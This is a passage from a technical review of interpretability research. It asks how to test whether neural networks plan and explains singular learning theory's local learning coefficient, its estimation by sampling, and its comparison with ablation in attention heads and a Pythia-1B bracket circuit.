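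The taxi network also shows that detours are an unreliable test of planning. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) reports that networks of this kind produced fewer valid routes when researchers forced them off their chosen turns, and attributes this to a faulty internal map. Beckmann and colleagues found that the map was nearly complete, but that the network was losing track of its position, mainly on long rides that were still far from the destination. A language model described in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) seems to have had similar trouble. When forced onto a different road on journeys it had originally got right, it then chose a passable road only 11.85% of the time. So a network can fail a detour test for reasons unrelated to planning, or pass one without planning by taking a new bearing on the destination after each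 wrong turn.

Networks may also ignore information that would help them plan. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, described the goal to maze agents by its exact distance from up to 256 landmarks. They then corrupted the larger distances until these tended to rank distant goals in reverse order. In a large maze, success fell by only 5 to 6 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no change. The agents probably used the description to identify the goal, not to judge how far away it was. But when the researchers gave one agent a more distinctive code for its own position, its success rose from 32% to 84%. We would expect this pattern if the agents had learned what to do at each place for each goal.

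### Predicting a language model's next moves

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for plans in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model navigated grids of up to 15 × 15 squares. It received the whole grid as text and reasoned in writing before each move.

The researchers trained probes on the activations at three tokens, either just before or just after the written reasoning. Each probe predicted the next ten moves at once, so it could not base later predictions on earlier ones. A five-move prediction counted as correct only if all five moves were right.

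The best probe predicted the next move with 41.5% accuracy and the next five with 7.3% when given activations from before the model's reasoning. Random guessing among four directions would get five moves right only 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%, of the time. The probe's next-move accuracy rose to 66.5% with activations from after the reasoning, but this is weak evidence of hidden planning because the model has usually settled on a move in writing by then.

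Random guessing is also a weak baseline. On an open grid, a probe that detected only that the goal lies up and to the right, and picked between those two directions at random, would get five moves right about 3.1% of the time (0.5⁵). Another probe might detect only the next move, with 41.5% accuracy, and predict that the agent will keep going straight. If the agent does so on 65% of moves, this probe would score about 7.4% (0.415 × 0.65⁴). Arghal and colleagues did not test either baseline, so the 7.3% may not reflect a plan.

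They considered whether the probe itself might be computing the moves. Other probes could recover the rough positions of the agent and the goal from the same activations, so a powerful enough probe could perhaps compute the moves from those positions. If so, they argued, larger probes should consistently do better, so they compared probes with one, two and four layers. After the reasoning, the two-layer probe beat the four-layer one, and even the one-layer probe predicted the next move about half the time.

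This control is more useful for the next move than for a plan. The four-layer probe was trained on only 3,000 journeys and may have overfitted. The one-layer probe also got worse quickly as the number of moves increased, so the evidence for longer plans depends on the probes with more capacity to compute them. A probe trained on the grid itself, like the baseline in the Sokoban work, would have been a more direct check.

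Interventions did not settle whether the agent plans. The researchers copied activations between grids with the agent or goal in different places. Copying a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Copying all layers at once did, but that replaces so much of the computation that it can't isolate a plan. A successful single-layer patch would not have isolated a plan either, because it would have changed the agent's position or target, much like moving the cheese.

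When Arghal and colleagues put a useless key in the grid, the model picked it up on 17% of journeys, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. As with the mouse, more than one target seems to attract the model. The study gives fair evidence that the model represents its surroundings and its goal, but it doesn't answer the sceptic's objection, because a probe could also predict a few moves of a model that only had a target and reacted to its surroundings.

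### Separating a plan from a target

Researchers can test whether an agent plans a route or only heads towards a target by changing something other than the target, such as by blocking the route. Suppose an agent at a fork is about to go north, and a wall is added six squares up the north corridor. An agent that only heads towards the target would walk up to the wall, whereas a planner would take another way from the fork. A network that sees the whole maze could also avoid the wall without planning if it had learned to react to distant walls, but it would need a great many such reactions to cover every place where a wall could go. The evidence for planning is stronger if probes also show the later steps of the route changing before the agent moves.

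The Sokoban agents did better when they had to wait, and such a gain from extra computation is also evidence of a plan. But a reactive agent that needs time to locate itself or the target could gain too, so the evidence is stronger if a decoded route improves during the wait. In language models, the extra computation is often written reasoning. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, since superseded, solved 96% of mazes given as images, but that models gave up when the path was too long to write out within the token limit. Those models were evidently planning in text, which is not evidence that they also plan in their activations.

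The most direct test of planning is to change an intermediate step and leave the target alone. The Sokoban interventions did this by writing "never" into the agent's entries along a corridor, while leaving the boxes, targets and walls in place. An agent with only a target and reactions would have no such entries to change. The Haiku experiments changed only the planned ending, so they aren't this kind of test.

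| System | Revises a blocked route | Gains from extra computation | Responds to a changed intermediate step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban agent | Yes, in five handmade levels | Yes | Yes |
| Leela | Only in puzzles selected for this | Not possible in a single pass | Partly, in lines longer than three moves |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested; only the ending changed |
| Cheese-seeking mouse | Not possible without loops | Not possible in a single pass | Not tested; only the target changed |
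| Manhattan taxi | Sometimes, but a compass would too | Not tested | Not tested; only position and direction changed |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested; only the agent or goal moved |

Only the Sokoban agent has passed all three tests. Bush and colleagues also report evidence against the view that their probes merely picked up correlates of the agent's next moves. When they gave the network levels with no agent on the board, so that no moves were possible, the probes still decoded routes from boxes to targets. However, they give only five examples, and in some such levels the plan later disappeared for reasons they could not explain.

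A sceptic could rightly call the kernels that extend these routes reactions, since each responds only to neighbouring squares. But any computation looks like a set of reactions at a small enough scale. If the reactions together build a route and the agent follows it, the agent has a plan, and the remaining dispute is about how well it evaluates that plan.

Researchers could run the intermediate-step test on the cheese-seeking network with fairly little effort. They could open a wall so that two routes led to the cheese, then make a second version of the maze with one square of the shorter route blocked. Next, they would copy the activations for that square from the blocked version into the open one, leaving the cheese channels unchanged. If the mouse then switched to the longer route at the fork, that would show that its choice depends on squares between it and the cheese. A negative result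 would be weak evidence because the network was never trained on mazes with loops.

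## The learning coefficient and the case for weight geometry

Copying the activations for one blocked square from one maze to another only makes sense if the network stores its route square by square. Researchers at Timaeus, an organisation that applies singular learning theory to neural networks, hope to find structure without first assuming how the network stores information. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) compares their method to how chemists shine light of many frequencies on a molecule and infer its structure from the frequencies it absorbs. The researchers consider many small changes to the data and measure how each component of the network would respond.

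On the general account in *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), the training data determines whether a maze agent ends up with stored reactions or a route-finder. The data sets the loss for every possible setting of the weights, and so the shape of the loss landscape. That shape influences where training goes and where it stops, and therefore the structure inside the finished network. This structure determines how the network behaves on new inputs.

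Developers mostly shape AI systems by choosing the training data, and then test the resulting behaviour. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues want a science of the steps between the data and the behaviour. They quote a warning from Sumio Watanabe, who has developed singular learning theory for over two decades, that inspecting the weights cannot reveal whether a network has learned what its designer intended, because many different weights can do the same job. The Sokoban research is a partial counterexample, since Taufeeque and colleagues read a planning mechanism from the weights, but only after they had found the right channels by looking at activations.

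Most people accept that a network's internal structure determines its behaviour, but the link between that structure and the shape of the loss is less obvious. To test this link, researchers need a way to measure the shape and a reason to think that the shape affects training.

### Volume and the learning coefficient

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, start from trained weights *w*\* whose loss is at least as low as that of any nearby setting. They choose a small tolerance ε and consider all nearby settings with a loss below L(*w*\*) + ε. Let V(ε) be the volume of these settings, which is a length if the network has one weight, an area if it has two, and so on. For small ε, the volume usually follows

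V(ε) ≈ *c* ε^λ,

where *c* is a constant and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). Halving the tolerance multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ). If λ is 10, for example, only about one in a thousand of the acceptable settings remains acceptable. Equivalently, it takes λ extra bits of information to specify weights to half the previous error.

The table works out some small cases, with every weight between −1 and 1.

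| Loss | Settings with loss below ε | Volume | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u*² | *u* within ε^(1/2) of zero | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| *u*⁴ | *u* within ε^(1/4) of zero | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |
| 0 (*u* is unused) | every *u* | 2 | 0 |
| *u*² + *v*² | a disc of radius ε^(1/2) | πε | 1 |
| (*u* + *v*)² | a diagonal strip | 4ε^(1/2) − ε | 1/2 |

When ε is 0.0001, the acceptable values of *u* cover a length of 0.02 for the loss *u*² and 0.2 for *u*⁴, which is much flater at the bottom. In the last row, *u* can rise freely as long as *v* falls by the same amount, so two weights face only one constraint. (The strip is what remains of a square of area 4 after removing two corner triangles whose equal sides have length 2 − ε^(1/2).)

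Lau and colleagues use the LLC rather than simply measuring curvature because curvature can miss whether the loss depends on a weight. For example, the loss *u*⁴ has zero curvature at *u* = 0, and so does the loss for an unused weight. Any measure that works only to second order, such as the Fisher information, therefore cannot distinguish the two. The LLC can, because it is 1/4 for *u*⁴ and 0 for the unused weight.

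The LLC also doesn't depend on superficial differences in how a network is written down. Replacing *u* with a new weight ten times as large makes every volume ten times larger but leaves the exponent unchanged. Many older measures of flatness change under such rescaling, even though the network computes the same function.

### Why neural networks are singular

Statisticians call a model regular if different weights always give different predictions and the Fisher information, which measures how fast predictions change as the weights move, is positive in every direction. The loss around a minimum is then bowl-shaped, and each of the *d* weights contributes 1/2 to the LLC, so the LLC is always *d*/2. A model that fails either condition is singular, as neural networks generally are.

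Three examples show why. If two units in a network have identical incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, as in the (*u* + *v*)² case. If a unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights don't affect the output. If an input *x* passes through two weights in turn to give the output *uvx*, doubling *u* and halving *v* leaves the output unchanged.

Suppose the correct output of that last network is always zero, so its loss is proportional to *u*²*v*². The perfect solutions are then the points with *u* = 0 or *v* = 0, which form a cross. The volume of acceptable settings around the centre is 2ε^(1/2) (2 + log(1/ε)). The exponent is again 1/2, but the volume also has a logarithmic factor because the two arms of the cross meet at the centre. The full theory includes these factors, although they matter less than the exponent.

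Exact values are hard to obtain for larger networks. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives a procedure that always finds the answer when the loss is a polynomial, but only for two weights. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, derived a formula for a small two-layer network that adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by a prime *p*. Each of its K hidden units squares its input and has 3*p* weights. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by any number and dividing its outgoing weights by the square of that number leaves the output unchanged, so one direction per unit is free. If there is no other redundancy,

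λ = K(3*p* − 1)/2.

With *p* = 53 and K = 1,024, the network has 162,816 weights. A regular model of that size would have an LLC of 81,408. The formula gives 80,896, only 0.6% lower, so rescaling alone gives this network little freedom. The LLC would be much lower if many of the units duplicated one another.

In experiments by Cullen and colleagues, the estimated LLC rose in proportion to K, although networks of every width learned the task. Networks that behave the same way can therefore have very different LLCs, so no particular value could show that a network plans. Comparisons make sense only between networks of the same design, or between stages of one network's training.

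### Simple for the network

A lower LLC means a simpler solution, but only in the sense that the particular network needs less information to specify it. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has a single weight *w* between 0 and 1:

f(*x*) = *w*⁸ f₁(*x*) + (1 − *w*⁸) f₂(*x*).

Here f₁ returns its input, while f₂ is a random look-up table. To produce f₁, the weight must be 1, and the loss rises as the square of the distance from 1, so the LLC is 1/2. To produce f₂, the weight must be 0, and the loss rises only as *w*¹⁶, so the LLC is 1/16. The look-up table is therefore the simpler solution by this measure.

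Lau and colleagues consider the example contrived. They suggest that a real network's weights are more like a program's source code than a dial that blends two ready-made functions. That seems plausible, but it is an unproven intuition. So a route-finder could still have a higher LLC than a collection of reactions, even if its description is much shorter, depending on the network's architecture and the mazes.

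### Accuracy against simplicity

The LLC matters for learning because, in Bayesian inference, it helps decide which solution wins. Bayesian inference does not settle on one setting of the weights. It gives every setting a probability proportional to

exp(−*n* Lₙ(*w*)) φ(*w*),

where *n* is the number of training examples, Lₙ is the average loss on them and φ is the probability assigned before seeing any data. A low loss makes a setting more probable, but a region can also gain probability by containing many settings with a fairly low loss.

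To find the total for a region around *w*\*, note that the exponential stays close to its peak wherever the loss is within about 1/*n* of the minimum, and soon becomes negligible beyond that. The total is therefore roughly the peak multiplied by the volume V(1/*n*), which gives exp(−*n*L) × *c* *n*^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm and dropping the constant gives the free energy,

F ≈ *n*L + λ log *n*.

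The region with the lowest free energy has the highest probability. The first term penalises inaccuracy and grows in proportion to the amount of data. The second penalises complexity and grows far more slowly. If two solutions have equal loss, the one with the lower LLC is more probable once there is enough data. If their losses differ, a simpler but less accurate solution can be more probable at first and become less probable than the more accurate one as the data grows.

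Suppose the complex solution has an LLC higher by δλ and a loss lower by δL. The two free energies are equal when *n* δL = δλ log *n*, so the critical sample size *n*\* satisfies

*n*\* / log *n*\* = δλ / δL.

For example, a maze network might have one solution made of crude reactions and another that is more accurate but has an LLC 100 higher. If the second solution's loss is lower by 0.02, then *n*\*/log *n*\* = 5,000, and with natural logarithms *n*\* is about 54,500. (The equation has another root just above 1, where the formula does not apply because it assumes a large *n*.)

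| Training examples | Penalty for the simple solution's extra loss | Penalty for the complex solution's extra LLC | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200 | 921 | Simple |
| 50,000 | 1,000 | 1,082 | Simple |
| 60,000 | 1,200 | 1,100 | Complex |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 1,151 | Complex |

Free energy is a logarithm, so small differences in it correspond to very large odds. At 50,000 examples, the simple solution is more probable by a factor of about e⁸². At 60,000, the complex one is more probable by a factor of about e¹⁰⁰. The probability therefore jumps from one solution to the other. The constants that the formula leaves out move the threshold somewhat. If they lowered the simple solution's free energy by 10 relative to the complex one's, the jump would come about 550 examples later.

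### Training is not Bayesian inference

Developers train networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a variant of it, not with Bayesian inference. SGD repeatedly adjusts a single setting of the weights to reduce the loss on small random batches of data. No one has proved that SGD ends up where the Bayesian probability is highest, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that it need not.

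They suggest that training a network for more steps may be like giving Bayesian inference more examples. Their main evidence is a study of small transformers trained on regression problems. The transformers first approached a general solution with a lower estimated LLC, then moved to a memorising one with a higher estimated LLC, as expected from the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity.

Cullen and colleagues are more careful about this analogy. They study grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns to generalise. The number of examples stays fixed throughout, so the formula for *n*\* cannot predict when the switch will happen. They use the theory only to rank the solutions, and attribute the timing to the dynamics of training. Averaged over 100 training runs, the LLC peaked and then fell as the networks began to generalise. The noise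 in SGD resembles the random sampling used in Bayesian inference under some conditions, but they say a complete theoretical connection is still an open problem.

Both results fit the theory, since the first network reached a lower loss with a more complex solution and the second reached a simpler solution at nearly the same loss. But the LLC rose as the first network began memorising and fell as the second stopped. We could not have told from the LLC alone what either network was learning, and the same would be true of a network learning to plan.

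Lau and colleagues found more evidence when they trained an image classifier with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum, changes that people believe push SGD towards simpler solutions. All three changes lowered the estimated LLC and raised accuracy on new images, even though the training loss had fallen to about zero in most runs. So SGD does seem to favour a low LLC to some extent, at least for this network. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, still call the link between Bayesian jumps and stages in ordinary training conjectural. They also extend the theory to reinforcement learning, replacing the loss with regret (the shortfall from the best achievable expected return).

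### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can measure a volume in a hundred million dimensions directly. The practical method disturbs the trained weights at random and records how much the loss rises. Lau and colleagues use the estimate

λ̂ = *n*β (E[L(*w*)] − L(*w*\*)),

where E[L(*w*)] is the average loss over weights sampled near *w*\*. The sampling favours settings with a low loss, in proportion to exp(−*n*βL(*w*)). The number β, normally 1/log *n*, makes this preference weaker than in ordinary Bayesian inference.

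The small cases show why this works. If the loss is *u*², the sampled values of *u* follow a bell curve and the average loss is 1/(2*n*β), so the estimate is 1/2. For *u*⁴, the average loss is 1/(4*n*β), so the estimate is 1/4. A steeper loss such as 50*u*² still gives 1/2, because the samples stay closer to *u* = 0.

The sampling method is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is SGD with added noise. It works as follows:

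1. Start from the trained weights *w*\* and record their loss.
2. Draw a small random batch of data and compute the gradient of the loss, the direction in which it rises fastest.
3. Change the weights by (*s*/2) [−*n*β∇L(*w*) + γ(*w*\* − *w*)] plus random noise of variance *s*. The first term moves them downhill, the second pulls them back towards *w*\*, and the noise pushes them in every direction.
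4. Repeat this hundreds or thousands of times, recording the loss at each step, and discard the early steps.
5. Average the recorded losses, subtract the starting loss and multiply by *n*β.

With a million examples, *n*β is about 72,400. If the loss rises by 0.002 on average, the estimated LLC is about 145. Each step takes about as much compute as a step of ordinary training, so the method is feasible even for fairly large networks.

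Someone has to choose the step size *s*, the strength γ of the pull and the number of steps, and the answer depends on these choices. The pull is there because the samples would otherwise drift far from *w*\*, but it also makes gently curved directions look unused. For a loss of *ku*², the estimate becomes

λ̂ = *n*β*k* / (2*n*β*k* + γ).

With *n*β = 72,000 and γ = 100, the estimate is very close to the correct 1/2 when *k* is 1, but about 1/4 when *k* is 0.0007. The true LLC describes what happens as ε shrinks to zero, whereas any estimate describes the landscape at some finite scale. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) also notes that a local coefficient requires choosing the size of the neighbourhood. Lau and colleagues conjecture that their version with the pull gives the true LLC under suitable conditions on γ, but they have not proved it.

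*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) reports that a poorly chosen step size can let the weights drop into a different solution with a lower loss, so that the estimate no longer describes the original solution. The step sizes in that paper were chosen by hand for each group of solutions. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) lists the settings for five experiments, and the largest step size is 300 times the smallest. Such tuning is reasonable, but a comparison between two LLCs means little if they were estimated with different settings.

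The method also assumes that *w*\* is a minimum. Networks in the middle of training are usually still on a slope, and even at the end there is no clear way to check that they have reached a minimum. On a slope, the samples can move downhill to a lower loss than at *w*\*, which would make the estimate negative. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, acknowledge that they usually apply the method during training, when a minimum is unlikely. They cannot guarantee the values they report for transformers, but think the estimates probably rank components correctly.

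### Checking the estimates against known values

Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, tested the sampling on deep linear networks, whose exact LLCs mathematicians have recently worked out. These networks only multiply their input by several matrices in turn, so each network is equivalent to a single matrix. But many combinations of matrices have the same product, which makes the loss landscape highly singular.

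The researchers compared SGLD with four other samplers on networks with about 100,000 to 100 million weights. They placed each network exactly at a minimum with a known LLC and ran each sampler with a range of step sizes. Every sampler was accurate on average at some step size, but a significant share of plain SGLD runs failed at the step sizes that gave its best averages. Two samplers that adjust each weight's step based on the size of recent gradients were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and more often ranked the networks in the right order.

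The researchers recommend one of these, RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, partly because its failures are obvious. When the step size is too large, this sampler returns values far above the theoretical maximum of *d*/2, or no number at all, whereas plain SGLD can return a plausible but wrong number. The recommended sampler also gave steadier estimates for the attention heads of a small language model, although nobody knows the true values.

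The benchmark is good evidence that sampling can recover the LLC of a very large singular network. But in this test the researchers could tell which step sizes worked because they knew the right answer. The errors also depended on the kind of minimum. Plain SGLD underestimated the LLC at the most singular minima but was accurate at more typical ones, where the recommended sampler overestimated it. The researchers could test the typical minima only in networks of up to about 10,000 weights. If a network moved from one kind of minimum to the other during training, some of the apparent change in its LLC could come from the sampler.

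There is also no proof that the samplers work here. The usual proofs require the gradient to grow at most linearly with distance from the centre. In a deep linear network with N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so the gradient grows much faster than linearly when N is at least 2. Hitchcock and Hoogland call the samplers' success an open theoretical problem.

### One component or one kind of data

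A planning mechanism might occupy a small fraction of the weights, so an LLC for the whole network would be of little use for finding it. Wang and colleagues define two refined LLCs. The first, the weight-refined LLC, measures the volume of acceptable settings for one component, such as an attention head, while all other weights stay fixed. SGLD runs as before but changes only that component's weights. The second, the data-refined LLC, keeps the trained network but computes the loss on different data, such as code instead of general text. Researchers can combine the two to measure how tightly code constrains a single head.

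The refined LLCs of a network's components do not add up to the LLC of the whole network. If the loss is (*u* + *v*)², the network has an LLC of 1/2, but so does *u* when *v* is fixed, and so does *v* when *u* is fixed. A component can therefore seem tightly constrained even though another could compensate for any change in it. Redundancy makes a component look less important than it is under ablation, but not under the refined LLC, so the two methods may disagree in informative ways.

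Wang and colleagues applied these measures to a two-layer language model with eight attention heads per layer. They tracked each head's LLC through training and used an algorithm to group the curves by shape. The groups matched the types that the researchers had assigned to the heads based on their behaviour. Within the second layer, heads that had memorised many common word sequences ended up with higher LLCs than heads that followed a simple rule, such as finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicting the token that came after it.

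Two heads that followed this rule had almost the same LLC on general text, but one had a clearly higher LLC on code. The researchers inferred that it had specialised in patterns common in code. When they removed each head in turn, the examples where performance dropped most without this one tended to involve punctuation and other syntax. A second method therefore supported a hypothesis drawn from weight geometry. The link between memorising and a high LLC also gives some hope of telling stored reactions from a general procedure. But the model was tiny, and memorised word sequences are a much simpler contrast to a general rule than a large set of elaborate chess patterns would be.

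For the Sokoban agent, one could compare the LLC of the kernels that extend its plans between open levels and levels with many dead ends. A higher LLC on the levels with dead ends might only mean that those levels are harder, so the comparison would also need other kernels and equally hard levels of a different kind as controls.

### Susceptibilities

A refined LLC describes a component on one whole dataset. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, instead ask how such a measure starts to change when the data shifts slightly. They mix a small share *h* of other data into the training data, so that the loss becomes (1 − *h*)L + *h*L′, where L′ is the loss on the other data. For a component C, let φ be the rise in loss when only the weights of C move. The average of φ over the sampled weights is closely related to the refined LLC of C. The susceptibility χ is the rate at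 which this average changes as *h* rises from zero, divided by *n*β:

χ = (1/*n*β) d(average of φ)/d*h* = −Cov(φ, L′ − L).

The covariance, Cov, is positive when the two quantities tend to rise together. It appears because mixing in the other data makes settings that do badly on that data less probable. If those settings also have a high φ, the average of φ falls. Researchers can therefore estimate χ from samples around the existing network, without retraining it on the new mixture.

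In the simplest case, C is a single weight with L = *u*², and the loss on the other data is twice as sensitive to it, with L′ = 2*u*². The mixed loss is (1 + *h*)*u*², and the average of *u*² is 1/(2*n*β(1 + *h*)), which falls as *h* rises. The susceptibility is −1/(2(*n*β)²). It is therefore negative when the other data constrains a component more tightly than the training data does.

The other "data" can be as small as a single token in its context. Baker and colleagues compute a value for every head and token, then subtract each head's average. A negative result suggests that the head helps predict the token, since changes to the head that raise the overall loss also tend to make the token less likely. A positive result suggests that the head lowers the token's probability, perhaps by raising another's. These values correlated very little with the effects of ablating the heads, so they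 provide information that ablation does not.

Each token then has a list of responses, one per component, and researchers can group tokens with similar lists. Gordon and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect these groups to be meaningful. They decompose the data into patterns and show that a token's list is a weighted sum of the network's responses to those patterns. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons have similar weights, so they should have similar lists. Groups found in a small language model appear to confirm this. Two tokens can also have similar lists because the network has not learned the pattern that distinguishes them.

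This approach comes closest to finding structure without guessing its form, because the researchers do not label any token as an example of planning. They still choose the components and the data, and they have to interpret the groups. If mazes with dead ends formed their own group, the agent might be searching for a way around in all of them, or it might just have learned a reaction to dead ends.

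## Can weight geometry confirm a mechanism found by intervention?

If ablation and patching have shown which components carry out a computation, researchers can check whether the geometry of those components' weights is consistent with that computation.

A weight-geometry measurement can confirm a mechanism found by intervention only if its result could have contradicted that mechanism. Suppose ablation shows that one component of a maze agent carries its route, and the LLC then shows that the loss tightly constrains that component's weights. This adds little if the loss tightly constrains every component that affects the output, because a component that only detects walls would give the same result. It adds even less if measuring the LLC is just another way of doing the ablation. A useful test needs a measurement that doesn't repeat the ablation and a prediction that follows from the claim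 that the component carries the route, but not from rival explanations.

### Attention heads with known roles

The clearest case of geometry separating components by function is still the small language model that Wang and colleagues studied. The LLC curves of its attention heads matched types that the researchers had assigned partly by ablation. Several checks suggest that this match was not luck, even though each layer has only eight heads. Four clustering algorithms mostly agreed, and groups fitted to one training run also sorted the heads of three further runs, with a few errors. However, the researchers chose the number of groups by eye, because the standard clustering scores were not useful with so few curves.

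At the end of training, ranking the heads by LLC gave nearly the same order as ranking them by resampling ablation, which replaces a head's output with its output on another input. The final LLC values therefore add little to what ablation shows. The LLC curves over training add more, since one of the two heads that continue repeated sequences stands out better in its LLC curve than in its ablation scores. However, ablation was better at picking out a head that spent part of training attending to spaces.

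In one case, geometry led to a prediction that an intervention could have refuted. Wang and colleagues measured each head's LLC on predictions made by a one-layer model, which can learn only simple word sequences. Partway through training, this LLC began to fall in several first-layer heads that seemed only to store such sequences. They guessed that these heads were shifting from storing simple sequences to supporting heads in the second layer, including one that closes brackets.

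They then disrupted only the information the bracket head received from those first-layer heads. The model became worse at closing nested brackets, starting at about the point in training where the LLC had suggested a change. By the end of training, the same disruption had little effect on brackets that weren't nested. This is good evidence that geometry can reveal something about a mechanism, but the model had only about three million weights.

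### A bracket circuit in a much larger model

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) found a mechanism in Pythia-1B by interventions alone and then measured its geometry. Confirming a planning mechanism would require the same order. Pythia-1B has 16 layers, each with eight heads and an MLP, which makes 144 components. Its developers released 154 checkpoints from its training.

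Pythia-1B reads strings of nested brackets of four types. Each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open. A programmer would solve this with a stack, a list that gains an item at the top when a bracket opens and loses it when the bracket closes. When the next token is a closing bracket, Pythia-1B predicts it correctly 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors are opening brackets, which are usually legal too. Among the four closing brackets, it ranks the right one first in 86% of cases.

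To find the circuit, Ji and colleagues ablated each component in turn. They also started from an ablated network and restored components until it recovered 80% of its normal preference for the correct bracket. They used probes, attention patterns and patching to assign 26 components to five stages: encoding the token, updating the stack, reading which bracket needs closing, choosing the matching token and adjusting the final prediction.

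In a test of the account on new strings, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8% when the 24 directions that encode the stack were deleted from the outputs of eight components. Deleting random directions left accuracy between 58% and 63%. The circuit is therefore well supported, though it keeps track of the past and does no planning.

To measure the geometry, the researchers changed the weights of one component at a time and used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones. The KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. The usual LLC estimate assumes that training has reached a minimum, which is a weakness. This method avoids that assumption because every checkpoint has zero divergence from its own predictions, and is therefore a minimum of this loss.

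They also kept the changes small enough to preserve the model's predictions, which the standard sampler, SGLD, failed to do. With commonly used settings, SGLD moved the weights by about three times their typical size. None of its 48 runs preserved the predictions, and nearly all the LLC estimates were negative. When the pull was strong enough to hold the weights in place, the samples hardly depended on the loss.

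Within the small region, the loss is almost exactly a parabola in every direction. The LLC estimate then depends only on the curvatures μ₁, μ₂ and so on, which come from the Fisher information:

λ̂ = ½ Σ *s*μᵢ / (1 + *s*μᵢ).

The number *s* is larger when the sampling gives more weight to the loss or allows larger changes to the weights. When *s* is small, the estimate is roughly *s*/2 times the sum of the curvatures, called the Fisher trace. When *s* is large, each curved direction contributes about ½, so the estimate is about half the number of curved directions.

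Suppose one component has a single direction of curvature 100, and another has 100 directions of curvature 1. Their Fisher traces are equal. With *s* = 0.001, both estimates are about 0.05, but with *s* = 1,000 they are about 0.5 for the first component and 50 for the second.

### How closely geometry follows ablation

At the final checkpoint, Ji and colleagues ranked all 144 components by LLC estimate and by how much the predictions changed when they set each component's output to zero. The rank correlation was 0.64, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was 0.51 among the heads and 0.80 among the MLPs. Components with larger effects on the predictions tend to have higher LLC estimates, but there are many exceptions.

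They then tested whether the two measures change together during training. For each component, they correlated the changes in the two measures between neighbouring checkpoints, controlling for the model's overall loss, the size of the weights and the training step. The table gives the median correlation for three geometric measures. For the last column, they replaced each component's ablation effect with the median effect across all components.

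| Geometric measure | All 144 components | 26 in the circuit | 118 others | Paired with the median ablation effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.12 |

The Fisher trace of a typical component follows the model-wide trend almost as well as it follows the component's own importance. Some of the signal is specific to individual components, since the traces of 82% of them matched their own ablation effects better than they typically matched another component's. But the correlation is only slightly higher inside the circuit than outside it, so nobody could have identified the components that match brackets by looking for a trace that rises and falls.

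One reason for the shared trend is that a component's loss landscape depends on the whole network, so its shape can change even if the component's own weights don't. Ji and colleagues combined weights from two checkpoints into hybrid networks to see which weights had changed the trace. The component's own weights accounted for only 21% of the change. Later parts of the network, which determine how strongly a change in the component's output affects the predictions, accounted for 44%, and earlier parts, which supply its input, accounted for 35%.

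The gain Fisher appears to match the ablation results clearly better than the other measures. For each component, it measures how quickly the predictions change when the researchers multiply the component's whole output by 1 + *g*, for a very small *g*. Once the researchers controlled for the gain Fisher, the Fisher trace had almost no remaining relation to ablation.

Setting *g* to −1 is zero-ablation, and the gain Fisher is the curvature along that same direction. A high correlation therefore mainly shows that the effect of a tiny ablation predicts the effect of a full one. The gain Fisher is useful because it measures a component's role without requiring a choice of replacement for its output, but it provides very little confirmation of an ablation result.

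The count of constrained directions is conceptually closest to the true LLC, which describes the limit of very large *s*. It is also more specific than the Fisher trace, but it barely tracks the growth of the circuit's own components. Ji and colleagues explain that these components become more important by acting more strongly along directions the loss already constrains.

A component with a single weight *w* shows how this can happen. Suppose its output is *cw*, training has set *w* to 1, and the loss is half the squared change in the output. Moving *w* then raises the loss by ½*c*²(*w* − 1)², so the LLC is ½ for any nonzero *c*. Removing the component raises the loss by ½*c*². If *c* grows from 1 to 10, removing the component raises the loss a hundred times as much, but the LLC stays the same.

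The count also kept growing with *s*. Between *s* = 10,000 and *s* = 1,000,000, it grew about fourfold for every tenfold increase in *s*, because the curvatures fall gradually towards zero with no clear cutoff. These measurements therefore can't determine how many directions a component really uses.

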